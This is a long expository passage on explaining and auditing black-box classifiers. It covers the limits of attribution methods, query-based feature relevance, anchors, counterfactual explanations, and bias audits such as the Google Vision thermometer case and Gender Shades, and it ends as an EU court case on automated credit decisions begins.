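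Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this problem extends to every attribution method that is *complete* and *linear*. A method is complete if the shares add up to the output minus the average output. It is linear if, when a model just adds up a separate function of each feature, a feature's share depends only on its own function. SHAP meets both conditions, and so does Integrated Gradients, which needs the model's gradients (the rates at which its output changes with each input).

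Suppose someone uses a feature's share to decide which of two behaviours the model shows near an input, such as rising or falling with income. Call the probability of recognising the first behaviour the specificity and that of recognising the second the sensitivity, each for the least favourable model. Then

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

A coin toss, which ignores the model, also reaches 1.

The proof generalises the table by showing that any share is compatible with any behaviour near the input. If a model depends on only one feature, completeness and linearity force that feature's share to equal the model's output minus its average output. The average includes inputs far from this one, so changing the model's outputs there can produce any share without changing its behaviour near the input.

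This requires some background data outside the neighbourhood of the input, and a class of possible models flexible enough to bend in this way. Neural networks are usually flexible enough, but linear models are not, so the theorem does not apply to them. The proof also assumes that the feature varies continuously, although Bilodeau and colleagues say it extends to features with more than a few distinct values.

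Because a worst case may not be typical, they also tested trained models. They trained small neural networks on five tabular datasets, including one of credit applications, and larger networks on three image datasets. They used attributions to judge whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. LIME and two gradient methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data, though not reliably, and no method beat guessing on the images. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a related failure for much simpler functions with a single group of correlated features, and shows that giving the group one joint share avoids it.

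The +0.1 at lender A correctly measures how far the applicant's score lies above the average, and the theorem does not show that Shapley values are miscalculated. People go wrong when they use this comparison with other applicants to predict how changing an attribute would affect the score.

### Querying the change itself

An outsider can find out what a change would do by making it and querying the model. At lenders A to D, two queries, for bands 2 and 4, show whether a slightly higher or lower income would help. To establish the correct answers in their experiments, Bilodeau and colleagues changed one feature at a time and evaluated the model at 20 values, which would cost an outsider one cent per feature. Their SHAP values took about 50,000 queries per explanation (500 groups times 100 background examples), which would cost $25, and were less accurate on these questions.

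They also calculate how many queries make such a test reliable. Suppose the output can change by at most *L* for each unit of change in the feature, and the tester wants to detect any effect of size ε within a range of width δ. An effect that rises to ε and subsides again must extend over a stretch at least 2ε/*L* wide, so a random query hits it with a probability of at least 2ε/(*L*δ). After *n* queries, the chance of having found it is

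1 − (1 − 2ε/(*L*δ))^*n*,

and a feature without any effect never causes a false alarm. With *L* = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five queries find the effect with a probability of 92%.

The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that have to change together. For ten features, such as ten pixels that might contain a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a detection rate above 90% takes roughly 20,000 queries, or $10. An outsider testing 20 attributes therefore has to choose which combinations to try. The estimate also assumes a known limit on how fast the output can change. No such limit exists when a lender returns only "approve" or "refuse", because one more euro of debt can flip the answer.

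## The few features that settle a classifier's decisions

Someone who sees only a model's decisions, such as "approve" or "refuse", can still ask which few attributes largely determine them. In *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, Koriche and Bounia (2026) studied this question for whole models. They trained neural networks on nine datasets, including the German credit data and the COMPAS records, and used queries to look for the one to five features that best determine each network's label.

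### Local and global relevance

Let *K* be a set of features. Its *local relevance* for an input *x* is the probability that a random input *z* gets the same label as *x*, given that the two agree on *K*:

P[*f*(*z*) = *f*(*x*) | *z*_K = *x*_K].

Its *global relevance* is the average of this probability over random inputs *x*.

The example lender approves the applicant with a high income, low debt and no guarantor. It also approves two of the other three kinds of high earner, so income alone has a local relevance of 3/4 for this applicant. For the one high earner whom the lender refuses, it is 1/4. For all four kinds of low earner it is 1, because the lender refuses them all. The global relevance of income is therefore

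(3 × 3/4 + 1/4 + 4 × 1)/8 = 13/16.

Checking a given set of features *K* is easier than finding the best set. An outsider draws pairs of inputs that agree on *K* and counts how often the two labels match. A thousand pairs take 2,000 queries, which cost $1 at the 2016 price, and give a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points.

### Sufficient reasons and anchors

The local version of this idea is older and was first defined using certainty instead of probability. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020) defines a *sufficient reason* as a minimal set of an input's feature values that guarantees the label, whatever values the other features take. According to *Logic for Explainable AI* (2023), some researchers call this an *abductive explanation*. For the approved applicant, the only sufficient reason is high income with low debt. An applicant who also has a guarantor has two sufficient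 reasons, because high income with a guarantor also guarantees approval.

An explanation that guarantees a classifier's decision can require many conditions. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* gives a hypothetical example in which six conditions, including citizenship and two years in a job, are needed to guarantee a loan approval. Among applicants who meet the two conditions on income and on debt relative to income, 98% might be approved regardless of the other four.

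Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) allow such exceptions in *Anchors*. An *anchor* is a rule that the input satisfies and that keeps the label the same with at least a chosen probability, 95% in their experiments. A rule's precision is the probability that the label stays the same when the rule holds, and its coverage is the share of inputs that satisfy it. For the approved applicant, "high income" has a precision of only 75%, so it is not an anchor. "High income and low debt" has a precision of 100% and a coverage of 25%.

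The search for an anchor starts from an empty rule and adds one condition at a time. It concentrates its queries on the rules that could still be among the best, keeps the ten best at each length, and returns the anchor with the highest coverage. For a model of loans on the website Lending Club, one anchor for a bad loan was a credit score of 649 or less. An anchor for a good loan combined a score from 649 to 699 with a loan amount between $5,400 and $10,000.

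Ribeiro and colleagues asked 26 students to predict what models would do with new inputs, and to answer "I don't know" when unsure. For a model that predicts people's incomes, students who had seen one anchor got 100% of their predictions right, compared with 68% for students who had seen one LIME explanation. However, the anchor group made predictions for only 43% of cases, while the LIME group did so for 89%. After a second explanation, the two groups were about equally accurate on this model, but on a model that predicts re-arrests, the anchor group got 96% of its predictions right, compared with 73% for the LIME group.

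Anchors can become too specific to be useful. One person was so close to the income model's cut-off that their anchor needed nine of the twelve attributes. Anchors can also cover few people. For one of the re-arrest models, the average anchor applied to 4.8% of people, and ten well-chosen anchors together covered about half. Koriche and Bounia instead look for one set of features that works as well as possible for everyone.

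### A classifier as a sum of terms

Their method relies on the *Fourier expansion* of a classifier. Let approval be +1 and refusal −1. Code the facts in the same way, so that *i* is +1 for a high income, *d* is +1 for low debt, *g* is +1 for a guarantor, and each is −1 otherwise. The lender's rule then equals a sum with one term for every possible set of features:

*f* = −1/4 + (3/4)*i* + (1/4)*d* + (1/4)*g* + (1/4)*id* + (1/4)*ig* − (1/4)*dg* − (1/4)*idg*.

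For the approved applicant, *i* = 1, *d* = 1 and *g* = −1, and the sum comes to 1.

Every classifier with yes/no features has exactly one such expansion, and we can find its coefficients by querying the classifier. A term's coefficient is the average, over all inputs, of the product of the output and the features in that term. For the term containing only income, the output and income have the same sign for seven of the eight kinds of applicant and opposite signs for one, so the coefficient is (7 − 1)/8 = 3/4.

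The square of a coefficient is the term's *energy*, and the energies of all the terms add up to 1. Let *W*(*K*) be the total energy of the terms that use no features outside *K*, including the constant. Koriche and Bounia prove that

global relevance of *K* = (1 + *W*(*K*))/2.

For income, *W* is 1/16 + 9/16 = 5/8, which gives 13/16 again.

To see why, we average the lender's output over all inputs that agree with *x* on *K*. Every term that contains a feature outside *K* disappears, because that feature is +1 as often as −1. We call the remaining sum *f*_K(*x*). The local relevance of *K* is (1 + *f*(*x*)*f*_K(*x*))/2. Averaging over all *x* turns *f*(*x*)*f*_K(*x*) into the sum of the squared coefficients in *f*_K, because the product of two different terms averages to zero.

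These formulas also show that adding a feature to the set can lower local relevance but not global relevance. For the approved applicant and income alone, *f*_K is −1/4 + 3/4 = 1/2, so the local relevance is 3/4. Adding the missing guarantor brings in two more terms, each equal to −1/4, and *f*_K falls to 0. The local relevance drops to 1/2, because the lender approves only half of high earners without a guarantor. Global relevance rises from 13/16 to 7/8, because its formula adds squares, which cannot be negative.

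### Finding the large terms

Twenty yes/no features give over a million terms, too many to estimate separately. Koriche and Bounia's algorithm, the Spectral Explainer, extends a 1993 method by Eyal Kushilevitz and Yishay Mansour that estimates the energy of whole groups of terms at once.

The outsider can estimate the energy of the group of all the lender's terms that contain income. The outsider draws one random combination of debt and guarantor and two random incomes, then queries the lender about both resulting applicants. The outsider multiplies each output by that applicant's income code, then multiplies the two results together. With low debt or a guarantor, the decision follows income and the product is always 1. With high debt and no guarantor, the lender refuses regardless of income, so the product is 1 or −1 equally often. The average over many such pairs is 3/4, which is the energy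 of the group (9/16 + 3 × 1/16).

If a group of terms has too little energy, the algorithm discards it. Otherwise it splits the group into terms with and without the next feature and estimates the energy of each part. The energies add up to 1, so only a limited number of groups can have enough energy to be kept at any stage. After the last feature, each remaining group is a single term, and the algorithm estimates its coefficient.

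The remaining steps need no queries. The explanation may contain at most *k* features. For each feature, the algorithm adds up the energy of the terms it has found that include that feature and have at most *k* features in total. It drops features whose sum is small, then computes *W* for every set of up to *k* remaining features and returns the best set.

Koriche and Bounia prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the global relevance of the feature set the algorithm returns is within ε of the highest possible. In their experiments, δ was 0.1 and ε was 0.35. Global relevance is never below 0.5, so any set meets the guarantee whenever the best set scores less than 0.85. Because the guarantee is this weak and the experiments used only 1% of the samples the proof requires, the case for the algorithm rests on its measured performance.

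### What determined the networks' labels

Koriche and Bounia turned every attribute into a yes/no feature, for example by splitting numbers at the median. This left 8 to 20 features per dataset, few enough to run each network on every possible input and find the best set. They compared the Spectral Explainer with *greedy selection*, which starts with no features and repeatedly adds whichever one raises the estimated relevance most. They ran each method six times for each set size from one to five. The table covers the five datasets in their main comparison.

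| Data | Features | Best set found, Spectral Explainer | Best set found, greedy | Relevance of five features, Spectral Explainer / greedy | Time for five features, Spectral Explainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 8 | 30 of 30 | 25 of 30 | 92.0% / 92.0% | 4 minutes |
| Tic-tac-toe | 9 | 30 of 30 | 21 of 30 | 75.1% / 74.6% | 7 minutes |
| COMPAS records | 13 | 30 of 30 | 26 of 30 | 89.0% / 88.8% | 16 minutes |
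| Mushrooms | 20 | 24 of 30 | 17 of 30 | 81.7% / 81.5% | 33 minutes |
| German credit | 20 | 24 of 30 | 21 of 30 | 78.3% / 77.9% | 41 minutes |

The Spectral Explainer found the best set in 138 of these 150 runs, against 110 for greedy selection. Across all nine datasets, it found the best set in 246 of 270 runs, against 211 for greedy selection. It also returned the same set in all six runs for each of the 45 combinations of dataset and size, while greedy selection did so for only 24. But greedy selection usually came close when it missed the best set. Its worst set fell 1.8 percentage points short, and the method ran in under a second.

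For the German credit network, the best three features were whether the applicant had no checking account, whether the loan ran for more than 18 months, and whether savings were below 100 marks. Their global relevance was 75.3%. These features divide applicants into eight groups, but the explanation doesn't include the label each group tends to get. An outsider would have to query some members of each group to find that out. A surrogate that gave every group its more common label would match the network on between 75% and 86% of inputs. This can be higher than the relevance because the surrogate always picks the majority label, whereas relevance measures how often two random members of a group get the same label.

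A high relevance score can also mean little when a model gives one answer most of the time. The network trained on a bank's marketing records is one such model, and three features reached a relevance of 94.9% for it. If a model refuses 97% of applicants, even the empty set has a relevance of 0.97² + 0.03², or about 94%. An outsider should therefore compare every result with the relevance of the empty set.

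### Cheaper to ask everything

Koriche and Bounia ran the networks on their own hardware, where queries cost almost nothing. Across all their experiments, one run of the Spectral Explainer took between 40 million and 40 billion queries, and one greedy run took between 50,000 and 2 million. At the 2016 price, a Spectral Explainer run would cost $20,000 to $20 million, and a greedy run would cost $25 to $1,000.

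Each additional feature allowed in an explanation multiplies the number of queries by about 4.2. For explanations with two features, going from two possible values per feature to six multiplied the queries by 101. An outsider who wants to keep actual ages or amounts, instead of reducing them to yes or no, would therefore need many more queries.

For a three-feature explanation of the German credit network, the published formula gives about 2 billion queries, or $1 million. But the network's twenty yes/no features allow only 1,048,576 different inputs, so an outsider could send each one once for $524, store the answers, and calculate the best set exactly. For three-feature explanations with the same settings, the Spectral Explainer needs fewer queries than sending every input only when there are about 32 features or more, and at that size it needs over 3 billion. At around 60 features, Koriche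 and Bounia found that the energy was spread so thinly that no feature survived the pruning step. The algorithm is therefore practical for an outsider only in a narrow range of cases, unless later versions need far fewer samples.

### A rule that greedy selection cannot see

Suppose a classifier looks at three of sixteen features and answers "yes" when an even number of the three are present. This is a *parity* rule. Knowing only two of the three features gives no information about the answer, so every set that lacks at least one of them has a relevance of 1/2. The set of all three has a relevance of 1. In the Fourier expansion, all the energy is in one term, the product of the three features.

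Greedy selection gets no signal when choosing its first or second feature. On parity rules with at least two features, it found the right set in 7 of 120 runs, while the Spectral Explainer found it in every run.

Koriche and Bounia also built a classifier to mislead greedy selection. It always answers "yes" if a decoy feature is present, and otherwise applies a parity rule to other features. The decoy alone raises relevance from 5/8 to 3/4, so greedy selection takes it first. No other single feature then raises relevance further, and with explanations of three or more features, greedy selection stopped after the decoy in 28 of 30 runs.

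Milder versions of the problem are common. In the example lender, adding debt raises relevance by 1/32 when the set is empty, by 1/16 when it contains income, and by 1/8 when it contains income and guarantor. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, prove that with independent features the gain from adding a feature never shrinks as the set grows. Greedy selection scores each feature by what it adds to the current set, which can be much less than it would add to a larger one.

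Greedy selection can miss the best features on real data, as it did with the tic-tac-toe network. The three squares that best determine this network's label are the centre and two corners. Greedy selection always chose the centre first, but in three of six runs it then chose the wrong corner. None of the nine networks came close to a pure parity rule, because greedy selection would otherwise have lost far more than 1.8 points.

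### A defendant both over 31 and under 25

For the network trained on the COMPAS records, the best three features were whether a person is over 31, whether they have more than two prior offences, and whether their age category is "less than 25", with a combined relevance of 86.2%. Koriche and Bounia generate the inputs behind this score by drawing each feature independently, at its own frequency in the data. Since 31 is the median age, roughly half of the generated people in the youngest category also count as over 31. The network's outputs for these inputs, which no real person could match, affect which set of features scores highest.

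The mathematics assumes that the features are independent. Koriche and Bounia can handle a feature that is present more often than absent by rescaling its two codes so that the feature still averages zero. But a term disappears from *f*_K only if the left-out feature averages zero for all values of the features in *K*, and correlated features break this condition.

Correlation between features can change a set's relevance. Suppose again that in the lender's records everyone with low debt has a guarantor and nobody with high debt does. Among these applicants, income and debt determine every decision, so their relevance is 1, compared with 7/8 when the features are independent. Koriche and Bounia leave correlated features to future work. An outsider with a large collection of real inputs can check a proposed set of features by finding pairs of records that match on those features and comparing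 the labels the model gives them.

### Is one decision easier to explain than a whole model?

Explaining one decision seems obviously easier than explaining the whole model, and Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, proves a version of this. Like Fossemò and colleagues, Rao treats an explanation as a simple function that approximates the model, either over all inputs (a global explanation) or in a neighbourhood of one input (a local explanation). Rao measures simplicity by the length of the shortest program that computes the function. A global explanation also works in every neighbourhood, so for a given program length the best local explanation is at least as accurate as the best global one.

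Rao also argues that the length needed for a local explanation grows only logarithmically as the permitted error shrinks. The global bound grows exponentially with the number of features. The proof of the local result is convincing only for neighbourhoods small enough that a single constant is accurate enough. Rao divides larger neighbourhoods into parts and gives each part its own constant, but does not count the length needed to store them all.

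Koriche and Bounia reach the opposite conclusion, that the global task is tractable and the local one is not, but they use these terms differently. Their explanation is a set of features, and they measure difficulty by the time it takes to find a good set, not by the length of its description. "Local" refers to a single input, but not to the inputs near it. For example, to judge how relevant the guarantor is for the approved applicant, they compare that applicant with people who differ in both income and debt.

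With this definition, a good global explanation can be a poor local one. Together, income and guarantor have a global relevance of 7/8, as high as any pair of the lender's features. For the approved applicant, their local relevance is only 1/2, while income and debt have a local relevance of 1. Rao's argument that a global explanation also serves locally does not apply here.

Even for strict sufficient reasons, which allow no exceptions, the comparison depends on the model. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, define a global sufficient reason as a set of features that settles the label for every input. They worked out how hard it is to find the smallest set of each kind:

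| Model | Smallest local reason | Smallest global reason |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | NP-complete | Polynomial time |
| Neural network | Σ₂ᴾ-complete | coNP-complete |
| Linear classifier | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |

A polynomial-time algorithm solves a problem in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. Most computer scientists believe that NP-complete and coNP-complete problems have no such algorithm, and that Σ₂ᴾ-complete problems are harder still.

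For trees and neural networks, finding the smallest reason is easier globally than locally because there is only one minimal global reason, which consists of every feature that changes the label of at least one input. A single decision can have exponentially many minimal reasons, any of which may be the smallest. For linear classifiers, the local task is easier because they add up a separate contribution from each feature. Ranking these contributions is enough to find the smallest reason for one input, but a global reason has to hold for all inputs. Bassan and colleagues also found that computing the relevance of a *given* set of features is equally hard locally and globally for all three types of model.

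The strict global reason is rarely informative, since most features matter for at least one input. For the example lender, it contains all three features. Bassan and colleagues (2026) therefore allow exceptions and look for a set of features that reaches a chosen relevance but would fall below it if any of its features were removed. Global relevance never falls when a feature is added, so starting with all the features and removing them one by one always ends at such a set. Local relevance can fall when a feature is added, so the same procedure can stop too early.

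For decision trees with independent features, Bassan and colleagues prove that the global task takes polynomial time. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues had already shown in 2022 that the local task is NP-hard. Bassan and colleagues prove both results for neural networks, with a fixed dataset standing in for all possible inputs. Koriche and Bounia object that such a dataset covers very few of those inputs. A thousand applicants, for instance, cover at most 0.1% of the possible combinations of twenty yes/no features.

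For neural networks, even an approximate answer to the local task is hard to compute. Bassan and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time method can guarantee a local explanation within any fixed multiple of the smallest possible size unless NP-complete problems can be solved in polynomial time. An outsider can still estimate the local relevance of particular sets. If the features are yes/no and each value is equally likely, the terms that the Spectral Explainer has found also give an estimate of *f*_K(*x*), and so of local relevance, for any applicant and any small set. A good estimate for one applicant may require finding smaller terms, and therefore more queries, because the missed terms themselves can add up, rather than their squares.

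A decision tree can also identify the features that settle a decision. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* cites a 2021 result by Blanc, Lange and Tan for inputs drawn uniformly at random. If a surrogate tree rarely disagrees with the model, the features tested on an input's path through the tree will, with high probability, have high local relevance for that input. An outsider who has already built a faithful global tree can therefore use it to explain the decisions for most applicants without sending another query.

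## A thermometer labelled as a gun

In April 2020, when the pandemic had just made hand-held thermometers a common sight, the non-profit AlgorithmWatch tested Google Vision Cloud, a commercial service that labels pictures. *Google apologizes after its Vision AI produced racist results* (Kayser-Bril, 2020) reported that the service labelled a picture of a dark-skinned person holding a thermometer as "gun" and a similar picture of a light-skinned person as "electronic device".

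Those two pictures differed in more than skin colour, so a second experiment used one photograph twice. The service returned the label "gun" for a dark-skinned hand holding a thermometer, and "monocular" when the hand had a salmon-coloured overlay. Kayser-Bril's later article *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes* gives the second label as "tool". Both may be right, since the service can return several labels for one picture.

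Google apologised. Its director of product strategy, Tracy Frey, said the company had found objects mislabelled as firearms "across a range of skin tones" and no evidence of systemic bias. Google adjusted the confidence scores, and by 6 April the "gun" label had gone. Agathe Balayn, a doctoral candidate who tried several images herself, also thought the service might be inaccurate without being statistically biased.

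AlgorithmWatch's result and Google's reply are compatible. The experiment supports a local claim, that this change to this photograph altered the label. Google denied a global claim, that skin tone alters labels generally. But Google's reply doesn't refute the global claim, because it gave no error rates. Errors can occur with every skin tone and still be much more common with dark skin.

### What else the overlay changed

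Everything outside the hand stayed the same, so something about the overlay changed the label, but not necessarily the skin tone. An overlay also changes the contrast between the hand and the device, and it can hide the creases and shadows that make a hand look like a hand, so a flat pink hand may be an unrealistic input.

An outsider could check this by putting an equally strong dark brown overlay on the same hand. If "gun" disappears again, the salmon colour was not the reason. They could also darken a light-skinned hand and see whether "gun" appears. AlgorithmWatch later ran a similar test on cartoon characters, and in most cases a dark overlay on the skin was enough to make Google's service label them as animals.

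"Monocular" is also wrong. If the service gave "gun" and "monocular" almost equal scores, many small changes to the image might have swapped their order, including changes unrelated to skin.

Google's correction made the question harder to settle. According to Kayser-Bril, the service now shows "gun" only when its certainty is high. Suppose the score for "gun" is 0.6 with the dark hand and 0.3 with the overlay. With a cut-off of 0.5, users see the label only for the dark hand. Raising the cut-off to 0.8 removes the label from both results, so users can no longer see the difference, even though the scores haven't changed. In 2015, after the label "gorillas" was applied to two dark-skinned people, a worse error, Google stopped returning that label at all, even for gorillas.

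### The smallest change that works

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed giving counterfactual explanations to the people affected by automated decisions. In its example, a person with an income of £30,000 is refused a loan and would have got it with £45,000. Everything else about the person stays constant, and ideally the change is as small as possible.

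To find one, they look for an input *x*′ that solves

min over *x*′, max over λ: λ(*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′),

where *x* is the original input, *y*′ is the desired output and *d* measures distance. The first term penalises missing the desired output and the second penalises moving far from the original. In practice, they raise λ until the output is close enough to *y*′.

The example lender refuses only one high earner, who has high debt and no guarantor. Approval is 1, refusal is 0, and *d* is the number of facts that change.

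| Change | Decision | Value of the formula |
|---|---|---|
| None | Refuse | λ |
| Lower the income | Refuse | λ + 1 |
| Lower the debt | Approve | 1 |
| Add a guarantor | Approve | 1 |
| Lower the debt and add a guarantor | Approve | 2 |

When λ is below 1, changing nothing has the lowest value, so λ has to rise. Above 1, two changes tie for the minimum. Both are correct counterfactual explanations, and the formula gives no reason to prefer either. An applicant with savings but no willing relatives would want the explanation about the debt.

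### Searching with scores or with labels

Wachter and colleagues used an optimiser that follows the slope of the model's output. An outsider who receives the model's scores can estimate the slopes by changing each feature slightly. With 20 features, this takes 21 queries per step, so 100 steps cost about $1 at the 2016 price. The search can stop at a change that is smaller than those near it but not the smallest overall, so they started it from several random points and kept the best result. The other results can serve as alternative explanations.

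A small change to the input usually leaves the label unchanged, so labels have no useful slope. The outsider can instead try larger changes until one reverses the decision, then work back towards the original input. If a lender refuses at £30,000 and approves at £50,000, the next query is £40,000, and each answer halves the remaining interval. Ten queries narrow it to about £20. If the decision switches more than once between the two amounts, this method still finds a switching point, but it may not be the one nearest the original.

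For yes/no features, the outsider can test changing each feature alone, then every pair, and so on. With 20 features there are 1,350 ways to change up to three of them, and trying them all costs 68 cents.

### When the nearest change is no help

The choice of distance matters as much as the search. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, their previous grade average and their score on the LSAT, the entrance exam. They looked for changes that would give each of five students an average prediction. When *d* was the plain sum of squared differences, the answers included previous grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4.

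Their preferred distance divides each feature's change by how much that feature typically varies:

*d*(*x*, *x*′) = Σₖ |*x*ₖ − *x*′ₖ| / MADₖ,

where MADₖ is the median distance of feature *k* from its own median. This formula tends to change few features. It needs a substitute for most yes/no features, because MADₖ is zero whenever more than half the people share a value.

With this distance, the nearest counterfactuals left previous grades unchanged. They changed only the LSAT score for the three white students, but for the two Black students they also changed race to white. One of the Black students would have received an average prediction if they had been white and scored 33.5 on the LSAT instead of 28.

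That student can't act on this advice, but it is valuable evidence that the prediction depended on race. The white students' explanations came from the same network. Their counterfactuals left race unchanged, which shows only that some other change was enough to alter the prediction, not that race was irrelevant. Wachter and colleagues therefore suggest giving people several different counterfactuals and considering which facts those people can change.

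The nearest counterfactual for a photograph is usually useless, because changes to many pixels that people can barely see can give the picture an entirely different label. The salmon overlay was a much larger change than necessary to change the label, but it tested a particular suspicion.

### One change for many people

Some methods search for changes that work for a whole group. For the example lender, "raise your income" reverses the decision for three of the five kinds of refused applicant. "Raise your income and lower your debt" works for all five and requires an average of 1.4 changes each. However, the applicant with low income, high debt and a guarantor would have to change two facts when a higher income is enough.

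*GLANCE* (2024) evaluates a set of such actions by how many people it works for, how much effort the actions take on average, and how many actions it contains. *COMRECGC* (2025) explains models that classify graphs (networks of linked items) by picking a limited number of common changes that cover as many inputs as possible.

*GLOBE-CE* (Ley, Mishra and Magazzeni, 2023) fixes only the direction of the change and lets its size vary from person to person. The counterfactual for input *x* is *x* + *k*δ, where δ is the shared direction and *k* is that person's step size. The method tries random directions of equal size, keeps the one that reverses the most decisions, and finds the smallest sufficient *k* for each person. It needs only the model's labels. Trying 1,000 step sizes for each of 100 refused applicants takes 100,000 queries, or $50, but repeatedly halving the range of step sizes would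 take only about 1,000 queries if each decision switches only once as *k* grows.

On the German credit data, the best direction first moved applicants to the fourth category of account status, which reversed 81% of refusals. In the usual coding of these data, that category means no checking account. If Ley and colleagues kept that coding, their summary accurately describes the model but would be strange advice for a borrower.

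A summary also has to show how many people each change applies to. Ley and colleagues built a model whose rules were biased against women, but most of the men it rejected had to change more than most of the women. Seven of eight machine-learning practitioners described this correctly from GLOBE-CE's summary, which included the proportion of people each change applied to, while none of the eight who used an older method, AReS, did.

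### From one photograph to a rate

AlgorithmWatch and Google disagreed about one chosen change and how often it matters. Wachter and colleagues themselves expect large-scale statistics to uncover systematic bias better than individual explanations do.

A *paired test* repeats the thermometer experiment on many photographs. Suppose an outsider collects 400 pictures of hands holding harmless objects, makes a dark-skinned and a light-skinned version of each, and gets these results:

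| | Light version "gun" | Light version not "gun" |
|---|---|---|
| Dark version "gun" | 12 | 24 |
| Dark version not "gun" | 8 | 356 |

The service mislabels 9% of the dark versions and 5% of the light ones. Only the 32 pairs with different answers contribute to the gap. If *b* pairs have the error only in the dark version, *c* only in the light version, and there are *n* pairs in total, the gap is (*b* − *c*)/*n* and its standard error is

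√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*)/*n*.

Here the gap is 4 percentage points with a standard error of 1.4, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.3 to 6.7 points. This would support the global claim for photographs like these, though Google could still truthfully say errors occurred across a range of skin tones. With 40 photographs and the same rates, the interval would run from about −5 to 13 points, which is too wide to show whether there is a gap.

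The 800 queries cost 40 cents. Two unrelated sets of 400 photographs with the same error rates would give a larger standard error, 1.8 points, because differences between the scenes would add noise. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), an audit of image generators, warns that single prompts or small samples cannot characterise models whose answers vary between runs.

### 1,270 politicians

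*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), the best-known audit of this kind, compared groups of real people instead of edited pairs. Buolamwini and Gebru collected official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, and had a dermatologist determine their skin types. In April and May 2017, they submitted the photographs to three commercial services that classify faces as male or female, and counted the errors.

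*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018, after all three companies had released new versions. The last column gives the gap it found between the highest and lowest group error rates.

| Service | Darker women, 2017 | Darker men, 2017 | Lighter women, 2017 | Lighter men, 2017 | Largest gap, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 1.5 points |
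| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 3.6 points |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 16.7 points |

IBM's system had an overall error rate of 12.1% in 2017, but it misclassified about 94 of 271 darker-skinned women and one of 385 lighter-skinned men. The 95% interval for the darker-skinned women's error rate is roughly 29% to 40%, so chance cannot explain the difference.

The photographs might explain the differences in error rates, since those from the European parliaments tended to be sharper. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked separately at South Africa, where the images were consistent and members' skin types varied most. Microsoft's service misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women there and nobody else. But this subset included only about 27 lighter-skinned women, and no errors among 27 people is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 10%.

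The audit shows a difference between groups, but not that skin tone causes it. Buolamwini and Gebru note that darker skin may go together with face shapes or styles of dress and grooming that were rare in the training data. An overlay comes closer to isolating skin tone, but a single overlay can't show a difference between groups.

The re-audit also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered. Amazon's service misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's 22.5%, and neither misclassified any lighter-skinned men. This suggests that being named had pushed the other companies to improve, but nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so we don't know whether they had improved too.

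The way an auditor counts answers can affect the measured error rate as much as the model does. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, while the re-audit found 17.0%. IBM had counted only answers with a confidence above 99%.

### Changing only the face

*Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) combines edited pairs with comparisons between groups. The researchers used an image editor to make ten versions of each of 48 photographs of people in six occupations, covering five races and two genders. Then they showed models two versions of the same photograph and asked which person probably earned more, which was better educated, and whom the user would feel more comfortable approaching.

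Each question involved 2,160 pairs. Chen and colleagues asked about every pair in both orders and kept a pair only if the model chose the same person twice. They discarded 19% of comparisons overall and 35% for the question about approaching someone, mostly because models refused to answer.

The models tended to choose men as the higher earners and women as the people to approach. On income, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the same group more than 90% of the time in about 79% of the 45 pairings. However, the prompt asked the models to guess how society might judge these people, even if the judgement reflected stereotypes. The answers therefore don't show whether the models tend to apply stereotypes or only know about them.

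The evidence was weaker in a task closer to a real decision, where the models recommended a salary after seeing a job title, a short biography and one of the portraits. When all occupations were pooled, the effect of race was statistically significant for Llama 3.2, nearly significant for GPT-5 (*p* = 0.055) and not significant for Gemini (*p* = 0.47). Pooling can cancel out opposite effects in different occupations, and Gemini's recommendations for cooks, for example, did vary significantly with race.

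The 45 pairs from one photograph share the same scene, so they are not independent evidence. For the paired and single-picture questions, Chen and colleagues calculated confidence intervals by resampling whole photographs. The effect of gender was distinguishable from zero in 11 of 12 combinations of model and question when the models compared two pictures, but in only one of eight when they estimated salary or education from a single picture.

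They also checked what else the editor had changed. Most of the changes were inside the face, but the expression differed from the photograph's usual one in 12% of versions. Leaving those versions out barely affected the pattern of answers about whom to approach. But in a smaller test with a second image editor, the gender gap in Gemini's salary estimates went in the same direction as with the first editor in only half of the occupations compared.

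## A refused phone contract in Austria and the checking of a provider's explanation

In the cases so far, outsiders worked out explanations themselves. European law also requires some companies to supply an explanation, and the recipient has to decide whether to believe it. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what such an explanation must contain. A Vienna court had asked for the ruling because it suspected that the explanation in its case was false.

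### Very good credit, but no contract

A mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman the judgment calls CK. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by the company now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, grants this right to people affected by fully automated decisions.

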